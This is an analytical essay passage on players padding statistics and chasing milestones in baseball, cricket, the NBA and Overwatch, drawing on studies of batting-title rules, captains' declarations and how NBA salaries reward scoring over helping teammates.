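So stopping at the right moment accounts for much of the bunching at .300, and there is no sign that hitters get better when .300 is at stake. James's home run totals fit this, since a player can't protect a home run total by sitting out. Only five players had finished a season with exactly 50, compared with twenty at 49. But some other totals do bunch. James found 49 players with 200 hits and 27 with 199, and Tanji found bunching at 20 home runs. A player who is one short of a round number may be less willing to take the last day off.

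### What the team loses

Nobody seems to have measured how many runs or wins teams lose because of this behavior. Tanji calls it inefficient because reaching a round number doesn't make a team more likely to win, but he doesn't estimate the loss.

Hitters who refused walks at the very end of the season must have lost their teams very few runs. At the usual rate, Pope and Simonsohn's 61 hitters would have drawn about five walks in total. Even if each missing walk had lost a team a full run, which is far more than a walk is worth, the total would be about five runs across all of major-league baseball in 34 seasons. Hitters may also avoid walks earlier in the last week, but nobody has counted those.

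Benching a regular hurts his team more, because it loses several turns by a good hitter. On-base percentage, the share of turns in which a batter reaches base by a hit, a walk or being hit by a pitch, gives a rough measure of the loss. The regulars on Lombardi's list who finished at .299 from 1976 on typically had an on-base percentage of about .370. *Coming through in a pinch* (Mains, 2019) gives a figure of .305 for pinch hitters in the first part of 2019. A regular bats a little over four times a game, so if hitters like these replaced him for a whole game, his team would reach base about 0.27 fewer times, which is one extra out in roughly every four games he misses.

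Even this probably overstates the loss. FanGraphs' *Updating the Pinch Hit Penalty, with a Few Rules of Thumb* explains that the same batter does worse as a pinch hitter than as a starter, so a substitute who plays the whole game should do better than .305. The practice is also uncommon. Scott and Birnbaum's sample has only 37 seasons in which a batter got the hit he needed and then stopped, about one a year in the whole sport. That count leaves out players like Callison, who were already above .300 when they sat down, so the true number is higher. But many of these games no longer affect the standings, so a few extra outs in them don't hurt the team in any way it cares about.

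### The minimum for a batting title

A hitter can stop playing at any point to protect a .300 average, but he needs a minimum number of plate appearances to win the batting title, which goes to the player with the highest average in his league. Without that minimum, someone could win it with two hits in three at-bats.

The minimum has changed several times, according to Major League Baseball's *Rate Stats Qualifiers*. Until 1919 a player customarily had to appear in 60 percent of his team's games, and from 1920 he needed 100 games. James writes that the Washington Senators used Taffy Wright as a pinch hitter in the last week of the 1938 season to get him to the 100-game minimum, the first case he knew of in which a team did this for a batting title.

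From 1950 a player needed 400 at-bats to qualify for the batting title, though *How about sensible requirements for the batting crown?* (Deane) dates the change to 1945. The rule created a worse problem, because a walk isn't an at-bat. In 1954 Ted Williams of the Red Sox led the American League with an average of .345. He had 526 plate appearances (Mains, 2019, *Close, and a cigar*), but 136 of them were walks and only 386 were at-bats. The title went to Bobby Avila of Cleveland, who hit .341.

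An exception in the rule at the time let a player who fell short of the minimum at-bats win if his average would still be the highest after adding enough hitless at-bats to reach it. Fourteen more outs would have lowered Williams's average to about .333, so the exception didn't help him. Swinging at bad pitches instead of taking his walks would have given him a better chance of winning the title, but it would have hurt his team.

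The Christian Science Monitor's *Recording Batting Stats* gives the Williams case as a reason for the next change. Since 1957 the minimum has been 3.1 plate appearances for each scheduled game, or 502 in a season of 162 games. Walks count toward it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fit the court to basketball players* explains the number as three quarters of the 4.13 turns that a regular averages in a game. The exception for players who fall short lapsed after 1954 and came back in 1967. If a player has *H* hits, *AB* at-bats and *PA* plate appearances, and *PA* is below 502, his average for the title is

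*H* / (*AB* + 502 − *PA*).

Each plate appearance a player is short of the minimum counts as an out. He can't gain by sitting out, because no result at bat is worse for his average than that out. Tony Gwynn of San Diego was four plate appearances short in 1996, with 159 hits in 451 at-bats, according to Fandom's *List of Major League Baseball batting champions*. The four extra outs lowered his average from .353 to .349, and he still won the batting title.

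The formula no longer applies once a player has 502 plate appearances. A regular who plays every day reaches that total after about 122 games and could then sit out the last 40 without changing his average. The rule works well for short seasons, but it doesn't stop a qualified player from sitting out the last weekend of a full season to protect his average.

### Bases that nobody defends

A runner steals a base when he advances without the help of a hit, a walk or a fielder's mistake, usually while the pitcher is throwing to the batter. Late in a lopsided game, the fielding team may not try to stop him. Scorers call this defensive indifference, and the rules have not counted it as a stolen base since 1920. The 1920 rule, quoted in Thornley's *Baseball Scoring Rules Changes Year by Year before 1950*, applied to a runner "allowed to advance without any effort being made to stop him."

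Baseball's defensive indifference rule is a sensible way to recognize an act that doesn't help the team. Whatever improves one side's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount, so if the fielders don't care whether the runner takes second base, they presumably think it hardly affects who wins. In the notation of the padding condition, Δm would be 1 if the scorer counted the steal, and ΔG is close to zero. Basketball has no such rule for uncontested rebounds, which count in full.

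But fielders can also have a good reason not to throw. With runners on first and third, a throw to second may let the runner on third score, so the catcher sometimes holds the ball even though he wants to stop the steal. Under the 1949 rules, which Thornley quotes, scorers were to credit the runner with a stolen base in that situation, but not when the fielders let runners go around the bases because the team at bat could not conceivably win. A comment added to the rules in 2007 instructed scorers to consider the "totality of the circumstances."

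A rule like this works only if scorers apply it. James remembers a story about Rocky Colavito, a slugger of the 1950s and 1960s, who took second base in a game that was getting out of hand. Scorers almost never enforced the rule then, so Colavito was credited with a steal. He joked afterward that he liked to get into every category sometime during the year.

The fielding team may also care about the statistic. If a runner is close to leading the league in stolen bases, his opponents could stop contesting his steals to keep him from getting credit. According to a poster in the forum thread *Why I hate "defensive indifference"*, the rulebook lets the scorer award the stolen base anyway if he thinks that is their motive. The scorer then has to judge the fielders' intent, which is much harder than seeing whether they contested the steal.

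## Cricket centuries and the captain's decision to stop batting

A cricket captain who keeps his team batting so that a teammate can reach a century uses up time the whole team may need to win the match, whereas a baseball manager who rests a .300 hitter for the last weekend loses only one good hitter.

In a Test match, the five-day form of international cricket, each side normally has two innings, or turns to bat. The batting captain can declare, which ends the side's innings early. Declaring too soon may give the opponents time to score the runs they need to win, while declaring too late may let them bat until time runs out, which makes the match a draw. Captains cannot declare in limited-overs cricket, where each side gets a fixed number of overs (sets of six balls).

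### What a few overs are worth

cricket.geek.nz's *When to declare* (2020) estimates the cost of waiting in a Test that England won against the West Indies. When England declared, the site's model gave them a 62.6 percent chance of winning, with a 27.5 percent chance of a draw and 9.8 percent of a defeat. If they had declared a couple of overs earlier, their chance of winning would have been 64.4 percent. The delay cost 1.8 percentage points, or about 0.9 points an over.

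A batter on 95 who scores 0.7 runs a ball needs about seven balls to reach 100. Two batters are in at a time and share the bowling, so those seven balls take a little over two overs. In a match like England's, a captain who waited for him would give up roughly two percentage points. A batter on 90 would need nearly five overs, and a captain who waited for him would give up more than four points at the same rate.

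These figures come from one model of one match, and the harm from batting on varies a great deal. With two days left and a huge lead, a few overs hardly matter. If the opponents have a real chance of winning, the extra runs may even be worth the time.

### The jump at 100

The economists Gauriot and Page (2015), in *I Take Care of My Own*, studied how both batters and captains behave near milestones. They used records of Tests and of more than 3,500 one-day internationals from 1971 to 2014. (Each side in a one-day international now bats for 50 overs.)

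Their method relies on the fact that a batter is worth almost the same to his team on 99 as on 101. He is equally skilled and about equally tired, and two runs rarely change the state of the match. Let *y* be something that he or his captain does, such as the number of runs he scores off the next ball. The average of *y* should change smoothly as his score rises, so any sudden break at 100 is probably due to the milestone:

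jump = (average *y* just above 100) − (average *y* just below 100).

There are too few balls at any single score to compare 99 with 101 directly. Researchers instead use regression discontinuity, fitting a curve to the scores on each side of 100 and measuring the gap between the two curves at 100.

In one-day internationals, batters slowed down as they approached 50 or 100 runs, then scored up to 40 percent faster after passing the milestone, according to cricket.com.au's *Queensland study finds strike rates decrease dramatically close to personal milestones*. They were twice as likely to get out just after the milestone as just before it.

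Suppose a batter with a score in the nineties scores 0.8 runs a ball when he could have scored 1.12, which is 40 percent more. His last ten runs take 12.5 balls instead of about 9. At the faster pace, the lost balls would have been worth about four runs to a team that has only 300 balls. But he is also less likely to get out when he bats carefully, so the team's net loss is smaller. Slowing down may even be the right choice, but suddenly speeding up after 100 looks wrong, because if caution was right for the team at 99, it should still be right at 101. He must be batting badly for the team on at least one side of 100, though we can't tell which from the change in pace alone.

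In a one-day match against Bangladesh, Sachin Tendulkar of India took 125 balls to reach 94, then another 13 to score the six runs he needed for his hundredth international century. At his earlier pace, he would have scored about four more runs from those 13 balls. India lost the match. Wigmore describes this innings in *Nervous 90s?* and reports that 43 percent of the time, one-day batters scored more than 10 percent slower in their nineties than between 70 and 89.

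Chance could explain most of that 43 percent. Ten runs take only about ten balls, so a single boundary (a hit worth four or six runs) changes the scoring rate a lot. By a rough calculation, a batter whose underlying scoring rate never changed would seem to slow by more than 10 percent about four times in ten. The increase from 28 percent in 2012 to 54 percent in 2017 is harder to attribute to chance, although those two years had only 43 and 50 centuries.

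### Test batters speed up

In Tests, by contrast, batters score quickly as they approach a century. Roberts, Little and colleagues (2023), in *Test cricketers score quickly during the ‘nervous nineties’*, applied the same method to 712 Tests played between 2004 and 2022.

| | At 99 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per ball | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Chance of a boundary, per ball | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| Chance of getting out, per ball | about 1.3% | 1.3% |

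A Test batter has no fixed number of balls to use up, which explains why he can slow down but not why he speeds up. Roberts and colleagues suggest that he may be rushing to end the tension. Or the fielding side may bring fielders closer to stop him from scoring, which leaves space behind them. A batter who expects a declaration also has a reason to hurry.

Wigmore's figures for the whole of Test history up to about 2017 may be consistent with a flat risk of getting out on each ball, even though they show more batters getting out just after a century than just before it. Of the innings that reached 95, 8.85 percent ended with the batter out before 100, while 10.57 percent of those that reached 100 ended with him out before he had added five more runs. Ed Cowan, a former Australian Test batter, blamed "a bit of a job-done mentality," but batters may be no more careless after a century. They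 score more slowly after 100, so they face more balls for the same number of runs. At the speeds in the table, they need about seven balls for the five runs before the century and nine for the five after it. With a 1.3 percent risk on every ball, about 9 percent would get out in the first stretch and 11 percent in the second.

### Captains who wait

Gauriot and Page found that captains respond to milestones too. In Test matches, they tend to delay declaring when a batter is close to a milestone, even though the team would do better if they didn't.

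The size of such a jump can exaggerate how many captains wait for the century. If captains ignored the milestone, 20 declarations made while a batter was within a few runs of 100 would split about evenly, with 10 just before the century and 10 just after. If six of the first 10 captains instead waited and their batters reached 100, the split would be 4 and 16. There would be four times as many declarations after the century as before it, although only six of the 20 captains had changed their decision.

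Wigmore's percentages imply that about 4,430 Test innings had reached 95, and that only about 35 of them ended with the batter unbeaten between 95 and 99. Some of those ended because the batter ran out of partners or time, not because the captain declared. Very few captains seem to declare when a batter is that close to a century. But a batter scores those last five runs in a couple of overs, so few declarations would fall in that period anyway.

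A captain who cared only about winning might also have a small reason to wait, because batters score faster just before 100 than just after it. The difference is 0.17 runs a ball, and the batter faces about three balls an over, so the captain gains about half a run an over, which is too little to explain much of the delay.

### Loyalty or fear of blame

Page told cricket.com.au that captains hope for something in return when they let a player reach his hundred. The player may try harder later, and so may teammates who appreciate the gesture. Gauriot and Page connect this with the economist George Akerlof's 1982 work, in which an employer gives workers high wages or recognition and they respond by working harder. A manager who only monitors workers and stops them from pursuing their own goals would lose that goodwill.

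The later benefit wouldn't have to be large to justify waiting. If waiting lowered the chance of winning one match by two percentage points, and the captain and his players had ten more Tests together, his gesture would make up for that if it raised their chance of winning each one by 0.2 points. No study of match results could detect an effect that small. Gauriot and Page offer this explanation as a conjecture and did not measure a later benefit.

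Captains may also delay a declaration because they fear public anger. In 2004 Rahul Dravid declared against Pakistan with Tendulkar on 194, six short of a double century. India had 675 runs, and Dravid wanted an hour's bowling that evening, according to *How many players have been stranded in the 190s by a declaration* (Lynch, 2020). India took no wickets in that hour but won by an innings, meaning Pakistan scored fewer runs in two innings than India did in one. Angry fans still burned or paraded effigies, according to Wisden's *The ten notorious declarations* (2012). A captain who had seen this might wait next time without expecting anything from the batter in return.

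If captains wait for a batsman's century in order to earn his loyalty, they should do so more often for players who will be in the team for years, and less often when they are about to give up the captaincy. If they wait because they fear blame, they should do so mostly for popular stars. Any test of the loyalty explanation should exclude innings in which the captain is waiting for his own century, since he isn't doing a teammate a favor.

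Captains may also misjudge when to stop batting. In *The Decline of the Follow-On in 125 Years of First-Class Cricket*, Fourie studies the captain's choice to make a side that is far behind bat again immediately. Conventional estimates suggest that this raises his team's chance of winning, yet captains often decline. But a captain who was bad at judging time would have no reason to stop batting just because a teammate had reached a hundred.

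Some captains declare even when a batsman is close to a milestone. In 1960 Frank Worrell of the West Indies had batted for more than 11 hours against England and was on 197, three short of a double century. His captain, Gerry Alexander, had signaled several times for him to score faster, and an English journalist who was there wrote that Worrell ignored him. Alexander declared midway through the final day. By then the West Indies had little chance of winning, so the declaration did more to discipline Worrell than to improve the result.

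Players also help their teammates reach milestones, as Adebayo's did in Miami. In a 1999 Test in Delhi, Anil Kumble of India had taken the first nine Pakistani wickets, and his teammate Javagal Srinath bowled wide of the stumps so that Kumble could take the tenth. Wisden reports that Kumble had done the same for Kapil Dev five years earlier, when Kapil was chasing a record. This looks more like a custom than a bargain, because Kumble had helped Kapil but it was Srinath who helped Kumble.

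### Mulder's 367

In July 2025 Wiaan Mulder, South Africa's captain, was 367 not out at lunch against Zimbabwe. He needed 34 more runs to break the Test record of 400, which Brian Lara of the West Indies set in 2004, but he declared, ending his team's innings. He said afterward that his coach, Shukri Conrad, had advised him to "let the legends keep the really big scores." South Africa won by an innings.

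By his own account, Mulder gave up a record out of respect for Lara's number, not to help his team win. Dale Steyn, a former South African fast bowler, asked why the same reasoning hadn't applied when Mulder passed Hashim Amla's national record of 311. Wisden argues that declaring to spare someone else's record also puts a milestone ahead of the match, which seems right. South Africa were so far ahead that batting on probably wouldn't have hurt their chances of winning either, so the decision is weak evidence of what Mulder would do in a close match.

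Mark Taylor's declaration for Australia in 1998 is a clearer example of how avoiding a record can hurt a team. He was on 334 overnight, level with Don Bradman's Australian record. He wanted to bat for another twenty minutes in the morning to tire Pakistan's opening batters in the field, but he declared because he thought people would assume he was batting for his own glory. Captains can waste time pursuing a record, but they can also give up a useful tactic to avoid looking selfish.

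### India under Gambhir

India's limited-overs team has tried to stop its batters from thinking about milestones. Gautam Gambhir became head coach in July 2024, and from his first series, in Sri Lanka, team meetings made it clear that there was "no place for personal milestones." The opening batter Sanju Samson described this policy after India won the 2026 T20 World Cup, according to CricTracker's *Ek hundred ho jaye toh mazaa aa jayega*. Each side has only 120 balls in T20 cricket, so a batter who slows down uses a larger share of them than in a one-day match.

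Samson, the player of the tournament, made 97 not out against the West Indies and was out for 89 in both the semifinal and the final. He admitted thinking it would be fun to get a hundred, but said he reminded himself how he had scored so many runs and kept playing his shots. His scores fit that account but don't confirm it, because batters who badly want a hundred also get out on 89, and an innings can end before a batter on 97 gets another chance to score.

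The title is weak evidence that the policy worked. India had excellent players, and the captain, Suryakumar Yadav, took over at the same time as Gambhir. Even without these complications, one tournament would be little evidence. Suppose the policy, if it worked, raised India's chance of winning from 25 to 30 percent. After India won, someone who had thought the policy equally likely to work or do nothing should be only about 55 percent confident that it worked.

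A better test would compare how fast Indian batters score just before and just after reaching 50 and 100, in matches before July 2024 and in matches since. The same comparison for other countries' batters would show whether the game as a whole had changed. If the policy worked, the jump in scoring rate at these milestones should shrink more for India than for other countries.

India's Test players, whom Gambhir also coached, were still chasing hundreds a year later. At Lord's in July 2025, KL Rahul was close to a century just before lunch. His partner, Rishabh Pant, tried a risky single so that Rahul could face the bowling and reach his hundred before the break, but Ben Stokes, England's captain, ran Pant out. Rahul reached his hundred after lunch and got out without adding another run. Good Areas' *The madness of milestones* argues that these two wickets lost India the chance of a healthy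 lead. Pant took the risk for Rahul's century, though the run would have helped India no more before lunch than after it.

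## What NBA salaries reward

Cricketers mostly chase hundreds for prestige. NBA players may also have a financial reason to care about their statistics, because a good season can add millions of dollars to the next contract. If teams pay for points and rebounds but overlook help that the box score doesn't record, a player who wants a raise has a reason to shoot more and help less. Checking whether teams pay this way requires a measure of a player's value that includes such help.

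### Judging a player by the team's score

A player's plus-minus is the number of points his team scores while he is on the court, minus the number its opponents score. It covers everything he does, including holding off an opponent so that a teammate can get the rebound. It is harder to pad than the box score. A guard can't raise his plus-minus by taking easy rebounds from his center, and he can try a long shot at the buzzer without lowering it if he misses.

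But a player also gets credit for whatever his teammates do. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) shows this with an invented ten-minute three-on-three game.

| Players on the court | Minutes | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | +3 |
| A, B, D | 3 | +2 |
| C, D, E | 2 | −1 |
| B, D, E | 1 | −2 |
| A, B, E | 1 | 0 |

A has the best plus-minus, +5, but he never plays without B, so it isn't clear which of them deserves the credit.

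Adjusted plus-minus, which Dan Rosenbaum introduced in 2004, tries to divide it between them. As *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* explains, the method splits a season into stints, periods in which neither team substitutes. It then gives every player a number β, chosen so that the following equation fits all the stints as closely as possible:

home team's margin per 100 possessions = (sum of the five home players' β) − (sum of the five visitors' β) + luck.

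A player's β estimates how many points he adds per 100 possessions, given who else is on the court. The small game leaves out the opponents' names and counts plain points. Applied to that game, the method gives these results.

| Player | Plus-minus | Adjusted | Adjusted, if B, D and E had lost by one | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 2 | 1 | 1.64 |
| B | +3 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| C | +2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
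| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| E | −3 | −2 | −2 | −1.78 |

The only minute of play that distinguishes A from B is the one B played without A, which B, D and E lost by two points. If they had lost it by one, A and B would have had the same rating. If they had tied, B's rating would have been 2 and A's would have been 0.

The last column uses a version that Joseph Sill proposed in 2010 to make the ratings steadier. It minimizes

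(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of every player's β²),

where a larger λ pulls all the ratings closer to zero. A player then gets an extreme rating only if there is a lot of evidence for it. *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (2026) describes the metrics based on adjusted plus-minus as the current gold standard for rating players.

Regularization can't supply information that the games don't contain. It gives two players who always play at the same time the same rating, which *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) defends as the intuitively correct answer. That is a sensible guess, but one of them may be contributing much more than the other. With AI agents, an evaluator can rerun the task with one agent left out, which nobody can do with a basketball game. A single number per player also doesn't show how well particular players work together. Josephs and Upton point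 out that two players who excel together and struggle apart may both be rated average.

### Separating help from scoring

Adjusted plus-minus gives a player credit for helping his teammates, but it doesn't show how much of his rating comes from that help. In *Productivity spillovers in team production* (2017), the economists Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Price built a model that separates this help from the rest of his contribution. Their 2015 draft describes the data, which cover 905,378 possessions and 656 players from the 2006-07 through 2009-10 seasons.

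Each player in the model has separate abilities to score, to help teammates score (his spillover) and to defend. A possession ends with one of the five attackers scoring or with nobody scoring. An attacker's chance of scoring depends on his own scoring ability, his four teammates' spillovers and the five defenders' ability to defend.

The model can separate a player's ability to score from his ability to help teammates score because lineups change. Suppose a forward scores often while a certain guard is on the court. He may be a good scorer, or the guard may be getting him easy shots. If the coach replaces the guard and the other four players all score less often, the guard was probably helping them. If the forward scores just as often whoever plays beside him, the ability is probably his own. The model compares all players this way at once, using both who scored and how many points the team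 got. If the same five always played together, it could not separate the two abilities, however many games they played.

Injuries, fatigue and foul trouble cause many substitutions, but coaches may also leave a player in because he is having a good night. Arcidiacono and colleagues checked for this by treating each player as two people, one for the games in which he played a lot and one for the rest. The averaged spillover estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the originals. When they dropped the fourth quarter, when coaches are most likely to change their usual strategy, the correlation was just under 0.8.

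Spillover is still much harder to measure than scoring. Player identity explains 83 percent of the variation in scoring ability across teams and seasons, and 50 percent of the variation in spillover. But the data have only about three observations per player, so player identity would explain roughly a third of the variation even in random numbers. Corrected for this, the figures are about 75 percent for scoring and 25 percent for spillover.

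Some outside evidence suggests that the model measures a real effect. In 2010 John Hollinger of ESPN listed the league's 15 worst ball hogs, and their spillover was 0.4 standard deviations below everyone else's.

Arcidiacono and colleagues estimated how much each ability matters by adding a fifth player to the four most-used players on every team in 2009-10. A fifth player one standard deviation better than average at scoring improved the team's margin by 2.7 points per 100 possessions. The same improvement in defense added 2.1 points, and in spillover it added 1.7, or 63 percent as much as scoring.

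Differences of this size would be hard to detect with plus-minus. The points a team scores on one possession have a standard deviation of 1.11 in these data, and the average player takes part in about 5,100 possessions a season, half of them on defense. Luck alone would therefore move his plus-minus by about three points per 100 possessions in a typical season, even before any attempt to separate his effect from his teammates'.

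### Anthony, Nash and James

Arcidiacono and colleagues also ranked players by how well an average team would do with each of them, then repeated the ranking with a model that left out spillover. Without spillover, Carmelo Anthony, who took more shots per minute than almost anyone, rated about 1.3 standard deviations higher. Steve Nash, the Phoenix Suns' point guard and a famous passer, dropped by about the same amount. LeBron James was the best scorer in the league but ranked only sixth overall in 2009-10, because his spillover was average and his defense was good rather than great.

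The paper highlights Anthony and Nash as notable players, and their shifts are easy to believe because they match the two men's reputations. Some of the largest shifts look more like noise. For example, Jon Brockman, a little-known reserve, rose by 2.1 standard deviations.

James became a free agent in the summer of 2010. The model predicted how often he would score with each of the four most interested teams, and how well his new lineup would do.

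| Team | Chance that James scores on a possession | Lineup's margin per 100 possessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 18.7% | +4.3 |
| Chicago | 17.5% | +13.6 |
| New York | 17.2% | +12.6 |
| Miami | 16.5% | +21.9 |

Of LeBron James's options, staying in Cleveland would have been the best for his scoring and the worst for his chances of winning. He went to Miami, where his points per 36 minutes fell by 8.5 percent in the first year, but the team reached the finals in each of his first four seasons, according to Price's IZA summary, *Production spillovers*.

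The James example shows that the best choice for a player's individual numbers may not be the best for his team's success. It doesn't show how much he added to either team, because Miami's lineup already had Dwyane Wade and Chris Bosh, and the paper gives no predictions for the teams without him. The paper does make that comparison for Amar'e Stoudemire, a high-scoring big man who left Phoenix for New York the same summer. It predicts that replacing an average player with him would improve New York by 2.6 points per 100 possessions and Phoenix by 1.6. In the model, a scorer is usually worth less to a team whose other players already help one another score, as Nash did in Phoenix. So even a perfect measure of a player's counterfactual contribution to one team could be wrong for the next team that wants to sign him.

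### What teams paid for

Arcidiacono and colleagues then compared the three abilities with players' pay.

| One standard deviation better at | Team's gain per 100 possessions | Pay in the next season | Average pay over four seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 2.7 points | +41% | +46% |
| Defending | 2.1 points | +15% | +18% |
| Helping others score | 1.7 points | about zero | +10% |

(The percentages are really differences in the logarithm of pay. The 41 percent for scoring corresponds to a raise of about 51 percent.)

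In the one-season comparison, teams pay nothing for spillover. This is partly because errors in measuring an ability make its link with pay look weaker. The last column removes some of that error by averaging each player's abilities over up to four seasons. In that column, players who are better at helping teammates do earn more, but the extra pay is still small for an ability worth almost two thirds as much to the team as scoring.

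Arcidiacono and colleagues conclude that teams undervalue spillover by more than a factor of five. Being better at scoring helps a player's team 1.6 times as much as being equally better at helping teammates, but it raises his pay 8.7 times as much. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 8.7 comes from estimates that adjust for experience, where the raise for helping is 4.8 percent, give or take 4.3. Without that adjustment, the raise for scoring is a little under five times the raise for helping, and spillover is undervalued by a factor of three. The team figures are also corrected for noise, but the pay figures don't seem to be, which would make helpers look more underpaid than they are.

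By the paper's calculation, a team could gain 5.3 points a game by giving up one standard deviation of scoring and spending the money on five standard deviations of spillover. But only five men play at a time, so the team would have to make each of them a standard deviation better at helping teammates with the money saved on scoring, and it is doubtful that enough such players are available.

Teams may have underpaid helpers because they couldn't easily see the help. Hollinger's player efficiency rating, a formula based on the box score, predicted pay slightly better than the three abilities did, and adjusted plus-minus did worse than either. *Mixing the princes and the paupers* (Simmons and Berri, 2011), a larger study of salaries from 1990-91 through 2007-08, found a similar pattern. With playing time and the other statistics held fixed, an extra point per game went with 4.3 percent higher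 pay the next season, an extra rebound with 5.5 percent and an extra assist with 2.6 percent.

If Birnbaum was right that about two thirds of a player's extra rebounds come out of his teammates' totals, teams were paying for many rebounds they would have had anyway. Simmons and Berri also report that shooting efficiency tends not to explain pay. So players who refused heaves in those years were mostly protecting a statistic that hardly affected their pay, unless they had a bonus like Harkless's.

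Teams may also have paid for scoring knowingly. Price points out that a selfish player may make his team lose more games and still increase its revenue, if fans like to watch him score. Spoelstra made a similar argument about Adebayo's 83 points. If teams were paying for that revenue, the salaries aren't a mistake, but they still give a player a reason to shoot when a pass would give his team a better chance of winning.

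### Fewer assists in the playoffs

Salaries show only what players have an incentive to do. Uhlmann and Barnes (2014), in *Selfish Play Increases during High-Stakes NBA Games*, argue that players act on these incentives, and do so most when the audience is largest. They compared how each season's 16 playoff teams played in the regular season and in the playoffs, from 2004-05 through 2012-13. Assists per basket fell from .59 in the regular season to .54 in the playoffs, and the drop was far too consistent to be due to chance.

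Harder defense could also explain the drop. A playoff team faces only good opponents, and it plays the same one up to seven times in a row, so the defenders learn its favorite passes. Coaches give their stars more minutes, and stars can create their own shots. Uhlmann and Barnes divided assists by baskets partly to allow for tougher defense. This works if defenses reduce all baskets equally, but not if they mainly cut off passes and force one player to beat his man alone. A better test would compare playoff games with regular-season games between the same two teams, using the same lineups.

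The same uncertainty affects a similar finding about close games. Dietl, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Performance under pressure and its impact on compensation*, studied the last five minutes of games, and overtime, when the score was within five points. Players had about a quarter fewer assists per minute then than at other times. Dietl and colleagues suggest that players may want the deciding points for themselves, or that passing simply takes too long. Players also did better in those minutes by an overall box-score rating, so having fewer assists need not mean playing worse. (Late fouls probably exaggerate both differences, since free throws add points but no assists.)

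The evidence that teams lose by passing less is also limited. In the playoffs, a team with 0.05 fewer assists per basket won about 0.8 fewer games, out of an average of 4.9. In the regular season, the same difference was associated with about 1.8 fewer wins, but that estimate was not statistically significant. A weak opponent makes both assists and wins easier to get, so the playoff result doesn't show that passing wins games. A drop in assists shared by every playoff team also couldn't have reduced their wins overall, because every game has a winner.

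Uhlmann and Barnes studied the salaries of 131 players who signed contracts after the 2003-04 or 2004-05 season. Each basket a player made was associated with about $22,000 more in later salary, and each assist with about $6,100 less. The evidence for the assist figure is weak (p = .08), with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about $13,000 to a gain of about $750.

In a fuller table in the manuscript by Uhlmann and Barnes, each additional assist went with 0.24 fewer baskets. Among players with the same number of baskets, an additional assist went with only $931 less in salary, which is indistinguishable from zero. Teams seem to have paid the players who passed most less because they made fewer baskets, not because they passed. Many of these players were probably point guards doing their job, and some may not have been able to score much more if they had tried.

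The larger sample doesn't show a penalty either. By Simmons and Berri's figures, a player who added one assist a game and lost 0.24 baskets, or about half a point, would gain 2.6 percent in pay from the assist and lose 2.1 percent from the lower scoring, so he would roughly break even. That is still little reward for passing, but it is much milder than a $6,100 penalty for every assist.

Large pay gaps within a team could also discourage players from helping each other. Simmons and Berri describe two teammates competing for one starting job. The more the job pays, the harder each works on his own game and, under common assumptions, the less he helps his rival. Yet they found no evidence in their data that pay gaps hurt teams. Teams whose players' statistics implied more unequal salaries won more games, and pay gaps that the statistics couldn't explain made almost no difference. This is only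 mildly reassuring, because a superstar makes his team's salaries more unequal and also helps it win.

### Has pay caught up?

The studies published since 2020 don't establish that salaries now follow a player's value to his team more closely, although front offices have far better data than they had in 2010. Some of these studies use older salaries.

Dietl and colleagues found that players who raised their performance in tight finishes earned a premium, which suggests that teams look beyond season totals. But their data end in 2016–17, because the league changed its salary rules the next season. *The relative wages of offense and defense in the NBA* (Ehrlich, Sanders and Boudreaux, 2019) compared the pay of 322 players in 2016–17 with their adjusted plus-minus. A point added on offense and a point prevented on defense are worth almost the same to a team, but teams paid as much for one point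 of offense as for two and a half to four points of defense. By a similar calculation from Arcidiacono and colleagues' figures, scoring was paid about twice as well as defense in 2006–2010. There is no sign that the gap has closed since then, but the methods are too different to show that it grew.

*The Relationship Between Players' Average Marginal Contributions and Salaries*, a small study by Biancalani, Gnecco and Metulini, uses the most recent salaries. It covers 73 player-seasons on three teams in 2019-20 and 2020-21. It rates players with a form of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. A player's rating is the change in the estimated chance of winning when he joins a lineup, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

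The measure explained 32 percent of the variation in the logarithm of pay when it took account of how often each lineup played, but only 11 percent when it did not. Much of the relationship between pay and value therefore reflects playing time. Good players get more minutes, but coaches may also use expensive players because the team has already committed to paying them. Win shares, a box-score estimate of how many wins a player contributed, showed the same pattern, with a correlation with pay of .59 for season totals and .39 per 48 minutes.

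Biancalani and colleagues also summarize *Estimating NBA players salary share according to their performance on court* (2020), which used machine learning to find what best explains a player's share of his team's payroll. Experience and minutes came first, followed by games, points, defensive rebounds and shot attempts. Defensive rebounds and shot attempts are easy to pad.

Comparisons of this kind are also less reliable because teams set most salaries before they see the performance, and league rules limit some of them. Donovan Mitchell was one of Utah's most valuable players by the Shapley measure in 2020-21, when he earned $5.2 million. He earned $28.1 million the next year because his first contract had ended. A study that matches salary with performance in the same season would make him look badly underpaid in 2020-21.

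A proper test would rerun Arcidiacono and colleagues' model on recent seasons, using only players who had just signed as free agents. If teams have learned to recognize players who help others score, the raise for spillover should now be close to two thirds of the raise for scoring. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

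## Individual metrics in team video games, for people and for AI players

An NBA team can weigh a player's statistics against what its scouts see, but a company that runs an online video game has to rate millions of players automatically. The rating helps decide whom each player faces, and many players care about it for its own sake. In a team game, the company can base the rating on wins and losses alone or add individual metrics such as kills.

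### Overwatch and personal performance

Overwatch, from Blizzard Entertainment, is a shooter in which two teams fight over objectives, such as a cart that one side escorts across the map. A player's Skill Rating, which had a maximum of 5000, rose when he won and fell when he lost. Blizzard also adjusted each change for how well he had played, so a player who performed well gained more points for a win and lost fewer for a loss.

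Suppose a player gains 25 points for a win, loses 25 for a loss, and can get two extra points per match, win or lose, by padding his statistics. If padding lowers his team's chance of winning by four percentage points, he loses 0.04 × 50 = 2 points per match on average, which cancels the extra points. He therefore benefits from padding if it lowers the team's chance of winning by less than four percentage points. These numbers are invented because Blizzard kept its formula secret.

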